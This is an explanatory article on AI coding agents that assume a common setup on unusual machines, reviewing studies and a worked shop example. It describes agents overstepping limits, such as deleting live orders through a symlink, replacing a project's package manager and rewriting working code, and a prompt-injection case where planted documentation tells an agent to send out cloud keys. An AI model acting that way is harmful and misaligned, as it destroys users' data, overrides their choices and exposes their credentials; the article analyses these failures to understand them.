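# AI agents that assume a common setup when the user's own is unusual

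## What it means for an agent to assume a common setup

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by issuing commands or tool calls and reading the results. Agents now write code, move files and install software on people's own computers. A computer's setup consists of its tools and their versions, its file locations, its settings and its permissions. Most setups resemble the ones that public code and documentation are written for. Some differ, by choice or by accident, and agents working on those machines sometimes act as though the common setup were in place, a behaviour called substitution.

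Suppose a developer runs a small online shop written in JavaScript. Most instructions for JavaScript projects assume npm, a package manager (a program that downloads the libraries a project depends on). This project uses a rival, pnpm, and its main folder holds pnpm's lockfile, `pnpm-lock.yaml`, which records the exact library versions. The developer keeps the keys to the shop's cloud account in `~/work/keys` instead of `~/.aws`, the hidden folder where Amazon's tools look by default. An environment variable, a setting that programs read when they start, gives the new location. The `tests` folder contains a symbolic link named `data`, which looks like a directory of sample records. The Linux manual page *symlink(7)* defines a symbolic link as a file that acts as a pointer to another file or folder. This one points to the shop's live orders, because the developer once wanted to test against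 real data and forgot to remove the link.

The developer asks an agent to add a library for formatting dates, clear out the old test data, run the tests and upload the result.

*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model that does the reasoning and a harness that runs a loop around it, executing the model's commands and feeding the results back. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) stresses that these commands run with privileges the user has delegated. Anthropic writes in *How Claude Code works* that the agent in its own harness, Claude Code, can run "any command you could run". So the agent in the example can read the keys, follow the link and delete the orders, just as the developer could.

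The model starts with no information about this particular machine. Its prior, meaning its assumptions before it inspects the machine, leans towards common setups because the text it learned from does. Command output can correct the prior, and so can a context file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The owner describes the project in this file, and the harness loads it when a session begins. The sample file that dos Santos and colleagues reproduce contains the instruction the shop would need, which is to install libraries with `pnpm install`, but the developer in the example has not written such an instruction.

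### Four failures that look alike from outside

At noon the developer finds a new file in the project, `package-lock.json`. npm's *package-lock.json* documentation says that npm generates this file whenever it modifies the project's list of dependencies or its folder of installed libraries. The file proves that somebody ran npm, but it doesn't show why. (People make the same mistake, and the pnpm project publishes a short script that stops an install when a colleague types the wrong command.) To find out what went wrong, the developer has to read the session log and check whether the unusual fact ever appeared in a command's output and what the agent did next.

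Perhaps the agent ran `npm install` without listing the project folder, which would have shown the pnpm lockfile. It then cleared the test data with `rm -rf tests/data/*`, in which the asterisk stands for everything inside the folder. Without the slash and asterisk, the command would have removed the link and left the orders alone. With them, the link becomes part of the path to each file. CS50's *symlink*, a manual page from Harvard's introductory computing course, explains that Linux follows links in that position in nearly every case. The command therefore deleted the orders, and nothing on the screen looked odd.

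Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, found a milder version of this in 900 logs from three models of that year. One task was to compute the average age of customers from a data file whose age column was named `AGE_YRS`. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts, but in 21 of those 22 it first guessed a wrong column name, such as `age`. Its code tolerated missing columns, so it reported an average age of 0.0 instead of crashing. The model inspected the column headings only after it read this output and identified the number as impossible. An agent gets no such warning when a package manager installs the right library in the wrong way.

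*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough count of such failures. The researchers sampled 30 failed runs of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini from each of two simulated worlds, one of everyday apps and one of household chores. In 11 of the app failures and 8 of the household failures, the agent had changed something without first getting the information it needed. For instance, an agent asked to delete a payment card across several apps deleted it in one and assumed that no other app stored it. The sample includes only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents act without the information they need across all runs. Neither world contains an unusual package manager.

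The log might instead show that the agent looked but ignored the result. Before clearing the test data, it listed the folder in detail, and one of the forty lines of output showed a symbolic link: `data -> /srv/shop/orders`. Its next command deleted the contents anyway, and it wrote nothing about the link. Jiang and colleagues call this an overlooked fact, and it accounted for 10 of their 30 app failures and 20 of their 30 household failures. They suggest that it happens more easily when the fact came up many steps earlier or is buried in a long response, as the link was here.

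In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted conspicuous, complete solutions in the environments of three agent tests. In the simulated apps, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in 97.54% of runs but called the command in only 0.53%. The gap was smaller on a set of command-line tasks, where the models came across the solution file in 79 to 81% of runs and opened or ran it in 37 to 50%. An agent might leave a posted answer alone because using it looks like cheating, so the result does not prove that the information went unnoticed. The planted solutions were also optional help, whereas the arrow in the shop's listing is a hazard. Still, these figures make it hard to be confident that an agent will act on one arrow.

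An agent may also notice the unusual fact and override it. In the shop, it writes that the project has a pnpm lockfile but that npm is the standard tool, then runs npm. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, reports similar behaviour in several models, which correctly identified a constraint and then reasoned their way past it. The paper calls this half-acknowledgment and proposes separating awareness failures, where the model does not recognise the constraint, from compliance failures, where it recognises the constraint but does not honour it. It offers the hypothesis, drawn from 25 cases, that the two may need different training. Roig's logs clearly show half-acknowledgment in DeepSeek V3.1, which sometimes established that a company was absent from a database and then reported the figures of one with a similar name, often acknowledging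 the swap in its reasoning.

The largest count of agents noticing a mismatch and carrying on comes from Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. They built 40 small Python projects in which the context file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 final replies, but in those runs 86.2% of its choices still followed the file. This is strong evidence that an agent can notice a mismatch without adapting to it. It is only weak evidence about priors, because the agent was following a written instruction, and Xu and Wu balanced the conventions so that a model's own habits would favour neither side. Their other agent, OpenAI's Codex CLI, mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 replies. We can't tell from the other replies whether it missed the mismatch or noticed it and didn't mention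 it, because distinguishing between ignoring a fact and overriding it depends on what the agent writes down.

The last and most thorough possibility is that the agent changes the machine to match the common setup. It deletes `pnpm-lock.yaml` and reinstalls everything with npm. When the upload tool finds no keys in `~/.aws`, the agent copies them there from `~/work/keys`. The tests then pass and the upload works, but the developer's arrangement no longer exists. This goes further than leaving a stray `package-lock.json`, which any use of npm does, because the agent removes or bypasses the unusual part of the setup so that its usual commands will run.

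Codex CLI did something similar in 20 of Xu and Wu's 80 runs, rewriting working code until it matched the outdated file. The median rewrite removed 198 lines from nine existing files, and when Xu and Wu restored the projects' original tests, the tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs. Again the agent took the pattern it imposed from a document. An agent that imposes a pattern from its prior would do the same kind of damage, but this experiment does not show how often that happens.

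### What substitution is not

Suppose the developer starts a second project in an empty folder and asks the agent to add a library, with no lockfile, context file or stated preference. If the agent picks npm, it has chosen a default, since there is no existing setup to contradict, and npm is a sensible choice. A default can still be a mistake when the user ought to decide. Liu and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash a request for World Bank data that left out the year, though the database held several years, and the model silently selected 2020. It should have asked, but inspecting the machine more closely would not have shown which year the user meant, whereas checking the shop's main folder would have shown that the project used pnpm.

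Assuming a common setup also differs from not knowing how to use an unusual one. An agent may see that a project uses a rare package manager and try to use it, but get the commands wrong because it doesn't know them. It can often learn them, and Anthropic's *Best practices* recommends having the agent read an unfamiliar tool's built-in help before using it.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a model is ignorant of the user's setup or is substituting a more common one. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Aware Code Generation*, asked models for code that would run in a particular Python environment and gave them the exact version of every library, so the models did not have to look for anything. Two of the smaller models, CodeGemma-7B and CodeLlama-13B, succeeded on the first attempt less than 1% of the time, and the larger ones had only moderate success. When a model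 calls a function missing from the stated version, the wrong code looks the same whether the model never learned what that version contained or learned it and still used the more familiar form.

An agent can disobey only if it has been given an instruction. If the shop had a context file with the line "always use pnpm, not npm", and the agent read the line, understood it and ran npm anyway, the developer could fairly call that disobedience. It would still be substitution of the overriding kind, but the developer's complaint would be that the agent went against a request, not merely that it misjudged a machine. In many such cases, a lapse is more likely than defiance. Anthropic warns that Claude treats CLAUDE.md as context, with no guarantee of strict compliance, and directs users who need certainty to a hook, a program that the harness runs before or after a command and that can block it.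 Agents can also depart from existing code because they are obeying an instruction, as Xu and Wu's agents did.

### Errors for the owner, obstacles for an attacker

The harm to the owner varies widely. A second lockfile is a nuisance, and a failed upload wastes an afternoon. The deleted orders are a disaster, and incident records include real deletions by agents. The harness may be of little help afterwards. Claude Code saves copies of files so that a user can undo its edits, but Anthropic says that a restore skips symbolic links and that the copies do not cover changes made through shell commands, which is how the agent deleted the shop's orders.

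The same habit might occasionally protect the owner. Suppose the documentation of the new date library contains a hidden paragraph telling any AI agent to send the user's cloud keys to an outside address. Planting such text in material that an agent will read is called prompt injection, and an agent that follows the attacker's instructions is compromised. Malware that calls the agent, or a thief with stolen access to it, can also compromise it. The compromised agent opens `~/.aws`, finds nothing and reports that there are no keys. The keys are safe for now because the developer keeps them in an unusual folder. Relying on an attacker's ignorance is called security through obscurity, and security engineers have long argued about its worth.

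That protection depends on the same failure to look that caused the trouble in the morning. The compromised agent still has the developer's privileges. It could learn where the keys are with a single command that prints the environment variables, or find them by searching the home folder. The fact that it gave up doesn't show that it was reluctant to steal. Liu and colleagues make the general point that when an error or a missing item prevents harm, nobody can credit the safe outcome to the model's judgement. Some unusual setups offer no protection even against an agent that never looks. Where the test data links to the live orders, for example, an attacker who tells the agent to wipe the test data will destroy the live orders along with the link.

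Anything that teaches the agent to check the machine before acting will therefore tend to help both the owner and the attacker. Writing down facts about the setup will tend to do the same. If the developer adds the location of the keys to AGENTS.md to prevent failed uploads, the harness will load that line at the start of every session, including the one in which the agent reads the poisoned documentation.

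## Why a model's expectations favour common setups

A model that knows nothing else about a machine can reasonably expect a common setup, such as cloud keys in the default folder, `~/.aws`. The problem starts when the agent sees evidence of a different setup and acts as before. Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much the agent's expectation should change.

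### How much a clue should count

The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the clue is on an unusual machine than on a common one. Suppose that 5% of machines have their cloud keys somewhere other than `~/.aws`, so the odds that any one machine is unusual are 1:19. Suppose also that 40% of the unusual machines have a subfolder called `keys` in the developer's `~/work` folder, but only 2% of the common ones do. The likelihood ratio is then 20. If the agent lists `~/work` and sees `keys`, the odds that the machine is unusual rise to 20:19, a probability of about 51%.

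Counting machines gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 machines, 50 have an unusual setup, and 20 of those have the folder. The other 950 have a common setup, and 19 of those have the folder. An agent that sees the folder is therefore on one of 39 machines, of which 20, or about 51%, are unusual. An agent that ignores the folder still puts the chance of an unusual setup at 5%. It is in effect using a likelihood ratio of 1, which treats the folder as equally likely on both kinds of machine.

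A prior can also legitimately outweigh evidence. If only one machine in 1,000 were unusual, the same clue would raise the probability to just 2%, and the common setup would still be far more likely. A prior becomes a problem when it doesn't match real machines. If tutorials mostly describe the default arrangement, a setup that exists on 5% of machines might appear in only 0.5% of the model's training text. With that prior, the clue raises the agent's estimate to only 9%, so the agent still expects the wrong setup even though it has followed Bayes' rule exactly.

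The arithmetic is probably not the obstacle. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models an invented world of protein classes, with the starting probabilities and the exact chance of each laboratory result, and asked for updated probabilities as results came in. Models that had to answer at once ended up giving the true class a probability more than 30 percentage points below an ideal reasoner's. Models that could reason first came close to the exact answer in the simpler version. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) adds early evidence that larger models update more consistently with Bayes' theorem. But Filbry and colleagues told their models which observations were evidence and how strong each one was, whereas an agent on the developer's machine has to recognise for itself that the `keys` folder is a clue.

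Models don't always stick to their priors, either. In a test from *AutoDiscovery* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o put the probability that health is a strong predictor of lifespan at 96%. After it read 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its estimate fell to 51%, as if it had no prior, whereas a formal update gave 74%. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) likewise reports that a model reacted more strongly to contrary advice than an ideal Bayesian would. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding that large models followed coherent outside text even when it contradicted their priors, and did so more readily when those priors were weak.

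These experiments directed the model's attention to the contrary evidence, whereas an agent can easily overlook a folder name in a long listing. That may explain why the agents that Engländer and colleagues studied left planted solutions alone but used them more often when a prompt directed their attention there. If so, the agent behaves as though its prior outweighs the evidence, but it may never have considered the evidence.

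An agent can hold a correct belief and still act wrongly. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a small OpenAI model walk through a maze drawn in text. They estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and its preferences from its moves. They then divided each move's shortfall into the part caused by uncertainty about the maze and the part caused by not choosing the best move given the model's own belief. Failure to act on belief accounted for about two-thirds of the shortfall before the model reasoned and a little under half afterwards. These shares are rough, because the estimated preferences predicted fewer than half of the model's moves in new situations. Still, the two parts correspond to two different errors an agent can make: overlooking the pnpm lockfile, or mentioning it and running npm anyway.

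### When checking pays

An agent doesn't have to settle for 5% or 51%, because it can usually look. Let *p* be the probability that the setup is unusual, *L* the loss if the agent treats an unusual setup as common, and *c* the cost of checking. If the agent acts at once as though the setup were common, its expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it checks first and the check always reveals the truth, it pays *c* and avoids the loss. So it should check when

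*p* × *L* > *c*

This is a special case of what decision theorists call the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace the principle to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966), and apply it to agents that can ask a user questions. Their agent estimates how well its best action would turn out after each possible answer, averages over the answers, and subtracts the expected result of acting now. It asks only if the difference exceeds the burden of asking.

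For the shop's new date library, suppose there is a 5% chance that the project uses something other than npm, and that the developer would need ten minutes to tidy up after a wrong install. The expected loss is 30 seconds. Listing the project folder takes about two seconds, so the agent should look. Interrupting the developer might take a minute, so it should not ask. If the agent then found a clue as strong as the `keys` folder, the probability would rise to 51% and the expected loss to about five minutes. Asking would then be worthwhile, but an agent that ignored the clue would wrongly fail to ask.

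When an agent is deleting test data, a link from the test folder to live orders is much rarer, perhaps one case in 1,000, but rebuilding the orders might take 200 hours. The expected loss from deleting without checking is 12 minutes, so both looking and asking are worthwhile. A two-second look would be worthwhile even if only one machine in 300,000 had such a link. An agent that acts whenever it is 95% sure will get most installs right but will eventually delete something irreplaceable. Dong and colleagues make a related criticism of agents that ask only when their confidence falls below a fixed threshold, since such a threshold doesn't depend on what is at stake.

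Checks do not always reveal an unusual setup. The plain `ls` command prints only names, so the link to the live orders looks like any other folder, and the agent needs the detailed listing to see the arrow that marks it as a link. A check that catches an unusual setup half the time is half as useful as one that always does, and checking has no benefit if the agent ignores the result. The rule also assumes that an agent that doesn't check will act as though the setup were common. Once the unusual setup is more likely than the common one, the agent might do better to assume the unusual one, which reduces the benefit of checking.

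Defaults are often sensible because checking wastes time when a mistake does little harm and unusual setups are rare. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) note in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* that well-known tools can speed up early work and make it easier for programs to work together. Boris Cherny, Claude Code's founding engineer, said of the tools used to build it, "We picked a stack the model was already fluent in."

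Questions can also become a burden. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) remark in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that an agent which asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites studies of office work and computer use in which people took extra time to recover from badly timed interruptions. This is a good argument against asking about everything, but a much weaker one against listing a folder's contents, which takes none of the user's attention.

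### What an average hides

If 95% of machines have the common setup, an agent that always assumes it will fail users of the other 5% on every task that depends on the difference. An agent that fails at random on one task in twenty also scores 95%, but any given user has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of three failures in a row. A developer whose keys are in `~/work/keys` is certain to get three failures in a row from the first agent on tasks that need those keys, and trying again won't help.

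Many machines can also be unusual in some way even when each unusual feature is rare. If machines had 20 features that varied independently, each unusual on 5% of machines, then 64% of machines would be unusual in at least one way.

Benchmarks can hide the problem. Many coding benchmarks run each task in a container, a packaged system with the necessary software already installed, so that every attempt starts from the same state. The people who build a container need the project's tests to run, and following the standard setup instructions is often the easiest way to do that. If none of the containers is unusual, checking the setup takes an agent extra steps without raising its score.

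Even when a benchmark contains a surprise, the score may not show how the agent dealt with it. Engländer and colleagues point out that pass rates cannot distinguish agents that adapt to what they see from agents that follow fixed routines. Trinh and colleagues likewise object that when a benchmark scores only the finished work, an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores the same as one that asks about it.

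To expose the difference, the researchers removed several essential facts from each task and gave agents a way to ask for them. With complete information, the four models solved 86 to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When the models had to notice the gaps and ask, the best of them solved 39%. The agents could not have found the missing facts by exploring, so the result is little evidence of whether they would have inspected a machine. The Chinese AI developer MiniMax describes another blind spot, which it calls scaffold binding. The popular coding benchmark SWE-bench usually tests a model in a single harness, so its scores don't show how well the model works in others.

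### Where the habit may come from

Researchers have proposed several causes in the way developers train models. The causes could all operate together, and the evidence for them is uneven.

One explanation is that common setups appear more often in public code. Twist and colleagues found that models overuse a few famous libraries. They name this frequency and later stages of training as likely causes, but tested neither. Ong, in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, calls training data the biggest driver, citing as evidence that Claude Code chose the same tools about 76% of the time when the request was reworded. That suggests the wording matters little, but a habit learned at any stage of training would produce the same result. Ong also describes a loop in which agents recommend popular tools, people publish more code that uses them, and later models learn from that code, though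 nobody has measured the whole loop.

Ong's tests used new projects, so they measured which tools a model chooses by default, not whether it substitutes them for a user's existing ones. Claude Code's usual choices for JavaScript in those tests included pnpm, which complicates the shop example. The setup a model treats as common can differ from the one most instructions assume, so a model that favours pnpm may wrongly assume it in an npm project.

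The closest available evidence on the effect of frequency is about facts rather than tools. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that models were less likely to follow a text that contradicted a well-known fact than one that contradicted an obscure fact. Each unit increase in the logarithm of a fact's popularity went with 31 to 40% lower odds of following the text. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that frequent exposure makes a prior harder to shift.

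Narrow fine-tuning, meaning further training on a small range of tasks, has more direct support. Engländer and colleagues found in tests that it made agents less likely to use what they came across. Such training often uses recorded sessions in which an expert's commands return what the expert planned for, so that, in their words, "the environment never contradicts the expert". They conjecture that the model therefore learns to fetch the information it expects and not to notice anything else. However, when they added disruptions to the training sessions, the agents used unexpected information no more often than before, which counts against a simple version of this idea.

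Rewards for finishing may teach agents to guess. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a puzzle in which an agent lifts cups to find a hidden object. Once the object can only be under one of two cups, a guess is right half the time, and a correct guess earns the same reward as an answer the agent checked by lifting another cup. Two standard training methods that rewarded only the final answer lowered average accuracy across three models and three sets of visual puzzles.

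Sin and colleagues then rewarded the agent for continuing while several answers remained possible and for stopping once it had enough evidence. On one set of puzzles, the share of attempts in which the agent answered with enough evidence rose from 8% to 51%. The models already guessed too early before this training, so the experiment shows that outcome rewards fail to correct the habit, but not that they cause it. Applying these results to coding agents is conjecture.

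Another weakness of a pass-or-fail reward is that it penalizes every failure equally. If leaving a stray lockfile and deleting an order history both fail the task, the reward gives the agent no reason to check more carefully before the deletion.

The remaining possible explanation is that models practise with a single harness. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, noticed that two newer Claude models sometimes added invented fields to the edit command of a harness called Pi, while older ones did not. Ronacher hypothesises that Anthropic now trains its models in Claude Code or something like it, which silently discards extra fields, and that this gives them a stronger expectation of what an edit command looks like. Heule and Katz of the coding tool Cursor report in *Continually improving our agent harness* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models learn different editing formats, and that a model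 makes more mistakes with the unfamiliar one. MiniMax similarly reports in *Aligning to What?* (2025) that the same model can seem "brilliant in one framework and useless in another".

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested the idea by running fine-tuned models, and the models they started from, in four harnesses on the same 500 software problems. One fine-tuned model solved 49.7% in the harness it had trained with and 20.4% in a minimal one. Its starting model scored between 14.0% and 27.6% across the harnesses. *DCAS* concludes that fine-tuning creates the gap. Fine-tuning clearly widened the gap in percentage points, but the proportional difference is smaller, since the starting model also lost about half its score in its least favourable harness. The fine-tuned models also beat their starting models in nearly every harness, so fine-tuning seems to have brought gains that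 carried over only in part, rather than making the models worse in other harnesses.

The training method may matter as much as the number of harnesses used in training. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), a model trained to copy recorded sessions produced a valid submission in only 17.7% of attempts in an unfamiliar harness. A version trained by reinforcement learning, also in a single harness, did so in 83.9%. This suggests that practice with only one harness is not enough to make a model rigid.

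## Tests of what models choose by default and how they treat unusual conditions

Researchers can measure a model's prior directly by giving it no machine to inspect. To find its defaults, they can ask for code without naming a tool and count how often the model uses each one. They can also state an unusual condition in the prompt and check whether the model still makes its usual choices. These tests can't show what an agent does when it can list a folder and read the result.

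### Popular libraries and Python

Twist and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and earlier, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 525 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a public collection of programming problems with reference solutions, and left out any task whose description named a library from its solution. They told each model to use an external library (one that does not come with Python) and collected three answers per task.

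All eight models used NumPy (for numerical work), pandas (for tables) and Matplotlib (for charts) more than any other libraries. Models used NumPy in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution doesn't use it. For individual models, up to 45% of the tasks for which they imported NumPy had a reference solution that didn't use it.

These figures probably overstate needless library use. A reference solution is only one way to do a task, and a model told to use an external library may use NumPy where plain Python would do, although preferences stayed similar when the researchers relaxed that instruction. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries, close to the 34 in the reference solutions, though Twist and colleagues find the low number surprising.

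Comparisons between rival libraries show models' default preferences more clearly. Models used pandas in 58% of computation tasks and never used Polars, a newer library with similar functions. Polars was gaining followers on the code-sharing site GitHub twice as fast as pandas. When asked to start a web server project, models used Flask in 88% of answers and the newer FastAPI in 9%.

To test which programming language models choose, the researchers described five projects for which programmers usually prefer fast compiled languages such as C++ or Rust, including a trading platform that must respond with very little delay. Each of the eight models wrote the initial code for each project 100 times. Python was the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no answer used Rust. For the trading platform, seven models used Python most often, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet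 mostly used Java. Python can be a reasonable choice for a first draft, so not all of these answers were mistakes.

When Twist and colleagues asked the models to rank languages for the same projects, the top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. Some models did not list Python for a project and then wrote it in Python. Asking a model which language it would use is therefore a poor way to predict its choice. The results also suggest that a model can follow a default even when it has information against it.

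### Claude Code's default tools

More recent evidence comes from Amplifying, a firm that measures which tools coding agents recommend and sells the measurements to tool makers. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, ran Claude Code with three models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6) on four small new projects. They asked open questions such as "i need a database, what should i use", never named a tool, and reset the project after each question. Claude Code also read the 2,430 responses and identified a main choice in 2,073.

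For package managers they had 135 responses from three JavaScript projects. Amplifying's *Package Manager* page gives these totals:

| Package manager | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm | 76 | 56.3% |
| npm | 31 | 23% |
| bun | 27 | 20% |
| yarn | 1 | 0.7% |

The choice of package manager was probably less random than the totals suggest. Ong and Vikati asked the question in five wordings, three times each, for every project and model. In five of the nine combinations of project and model, the split was exactly 60% pnpm, 20% npm and 20% bun, as would happen if three wordings always led to pnpm, one to npm and one to bun. Their other figures fit this explanation: three of the five wordings shared the same top choice, and repeated runs agreed 93% of the time. Wording seems to have mattered a great deal for package managers, though it mattered less on average across all kinds of tool.

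In one published answer, Opus 4.6 was asked which package manager to use for an invoicing app. It recommended pnpm and gave commands that delete npm's lockfile and reinstall everything with pnpm. This was a fair response because the developer had asked for a recommendation. If the developer had only asked for a date library, defaulting to pnpm and giving the same commands would have replaced the project's package manager without permission.

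In 136 of the 2,430 responses, Claude Code asked a clarifying question and made no recommendation that Ong and Vikati could count.

### Why the default need not be the most widely used tool

npm comes with Node.js, the program that most developers use to run JavaScript outside a browser. Yet Claude Code chose pnpm more than twice as often. Redux, long a standard library for managing the state of web apps, was the main choice in none of 88 responses, although Claude Code mentioned it 23 times. The agent evidently knew of Redux and preferred something else.

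A likely reason is that an established tool can run on millions of computers while people write tutorials about its newer rivals. Ong and Vikati found that newer models tended to choose newer tools. To connect a JavaScript project to a database, Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma (released in 2019) 79% of the time and Drizzle (released in 2022) the rest of the time, while Opus 4.6 always chose Drizzle.

This reverses the preference for older libraries that Twist and colleagues saw in earlier models. Ong and Vikati suggest that more recent training text explains the shift, but they acknowledge they can't separate how often a tool appears in training from how good it is. Sonnet and Opus also differ in ways other than the date of their training text.

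Training choices can also create a preference. Twist and colleagues point out that the models answer in Python more often than its share of public code would suggest. They suspect that developers either select extra Python for training or encourage its use later.

A model may also favour products from the company that made it. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compared two agents' answers to the same questions about the same projects. Asked which program should run the JavaScript, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6 chose Bun in 63% of 30 responses, whereas OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3 chose Node.js in 50% and Bun in 13%. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025. The difference could have other causes, as Amplifying acknowledges, and 30 responses per agent is a small sample.

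Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested this more carefully. They wrote 20 programming scenarios that call for an outside service, such as translation or message delivery, where several companies offer a comparable one. For each of ten models with ties to such a company, they measured how often the model chose that company's service. Because any model might pick a popular service, they then subtracted how often three models without such ties, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, chose the same company.

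Six of the ten models favoured their own company by a statistically significant margin, the largest being 18.8 percentage points. When the models worked as agents and built ten-file projects, the largest margin rose to 39.2 points. The first choice also tended to carry over to later files. In the strongest case, when an agent chose its own company's service in the first file, that company appeared in 90.3% of later files whose tasks didn't depend on the choice. Some of this may be sensible, since one supplier is easier to manage than several.

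An ordinary setup can therefore still go against an agent's default, as a Node.js project does with Claude Code's apparent preference for Bun.

These defaults do more harm when they override choices the user has already made. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) reports cases in which models replaced a service that the user's code already used. One of the researchers had asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a speech program that was missing some variables. The program used the free, open-source Dragonfly. Gemini rewrote it to use Google Speech Recognition, a paid service, while GPT-3.5 Turbo fixed the fault and kept Dragonfly.

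This is a simple case of substitution, because the user's choice was in the prompt and the user asked only for the code to be repaired. Zhang and colleagues found such replacements across seven models from 2024 or earlier. Instructions designed to reduce the bias made replacements less common but did not remove the underlying preference. A bias toward the maker's own products can't be the whole explanation, because other companies' models also often used Google's services. DeepSeek-V2.5 used them in 98.6% of its speech recognition programs.

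### Familiar problems with an unusual condition

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested for the same tendency in mathematics and puzzles. The researchers altered well-known problems so that the usual solution no longer worked, and stated the alteration in the question. The maths problems came from AIME, an American school competition, and MATH500, a standard test set. A language model proposed five altered versions of each of 220 originals. Another model and a human checker then removed versions that were contradictory, unsolvable or too similar to the original, leaving 84. The researchers added 80 puzzles built on ten classic ideas.

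One altered puzzle is based on Fibonacci's rabbits. In the classic version, each newborn pair takes a month to mature and then produces another pair every month. The number of pairs goes 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, with each number the sum of the two before it. In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile. No rabbits are ever born, so the number of pairs stays at 1.

A model without long reasoning answered this correctly. In the terms used for the shop's agent, a reasoning model (one trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering) noticed the unusual condition and overrode it. It dismissed the literal meaning as too trivial, decided that the rabbits must be temporarily infertile, and returned to the Fibonacci sequence.

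Jang and colleagues sort such errors into three kinds. In interpretation overload, the model keeps reinterpreting a plain statement, as it did with the rabbits. In input distrust, it treats the user's input as a mistake. For example, when one prompt stated that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a famous puzzle about moving discs between pegs, the model treated that statement as a typo. In partial instruction attention, it works from only some of the stated conditions.

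To separate overriding a condition from misunderstanding it, the researchers scored accuracy only on attempts in which the model seemed to understand the condition. If a model tries the rabbit puzzle 16 times, seems to understand the condition in 12 attempts and answers 6 of those correctly, its score is 6/12, or 50%, regardless of the other four. The table gives this score for the puzzles, along with accuracy over all attempts.

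| Models compared | Correct when the model grasped the condition (without / with long reasoning) | Correct in all attempts (without / with long reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 74% / 38% | 68% / 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74% / 38% | 65% / 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% / 66% | 73% / 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 66% / 52% | 54% / 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% / 69% | 66% / 66% |
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 41% / 39% | 30% / 38% |

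Plain accuracy is the safer comparison because it doesn't depend on judging whether each attempt had grasped the condition. GPT-4o-mini made that judgment by checking whether the attempt's first 15 paragraphs resembled the reference solution. A model that doesn't reason at length may finish within 15 paragraphs, so the judge could see its final answer and might count mainly the successful attempts as having grasped the condition. On plain accuracy, the two Qwen3 models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored at least 20 points lower with long reasoning. Gemini scored almost the same with or without it, and QwQ-32B scored higher than the model it was built from.

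The maths results mostly show the same pattern. On the altered AIME problems, Qwen3-235B scored 46% without long reasoning and 24% with it, counting attempts that recognised the condition. But these scores are less reliable because some answers in the key are wrong. One of the six sample problems printed in the paper asks for every number *x* that makes (*x*² + 2*x* + 1)/(*x*² − 1) equal 2. The key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so a model that correctly answers 3 would be marked wrong. Another sample asks for the smallest positive value of a fraction built from the digits 1 to 9. The key gives 1/36, but 1/84 is possible.

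When the researchers stopped Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens (pieces of words), its score on the altered AIME problems rose from 33% to 54%, but its score on the original problems fell from 75% to 31%. More reasoning did sometimes help on altered problems, since OpenAI's o4-mini did better on the altered maths at higher effort settings than at the lowest.

Telling the model that the problem contained no typing errors also helped. The most effective wording raised Qwen3-32B's score on the altered AIME problems to 45%. This suggests that the model sometimes overrode the stated conditions because it doubted that the user meant them. That doubt is understandable when a famous puzzle includes a condition that makes it trivial, since few users ask trick questions. A lockfile leaves less room for doubt because it records what a package manager did, but an agent could still decide that somebody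 had left it behind by accident.

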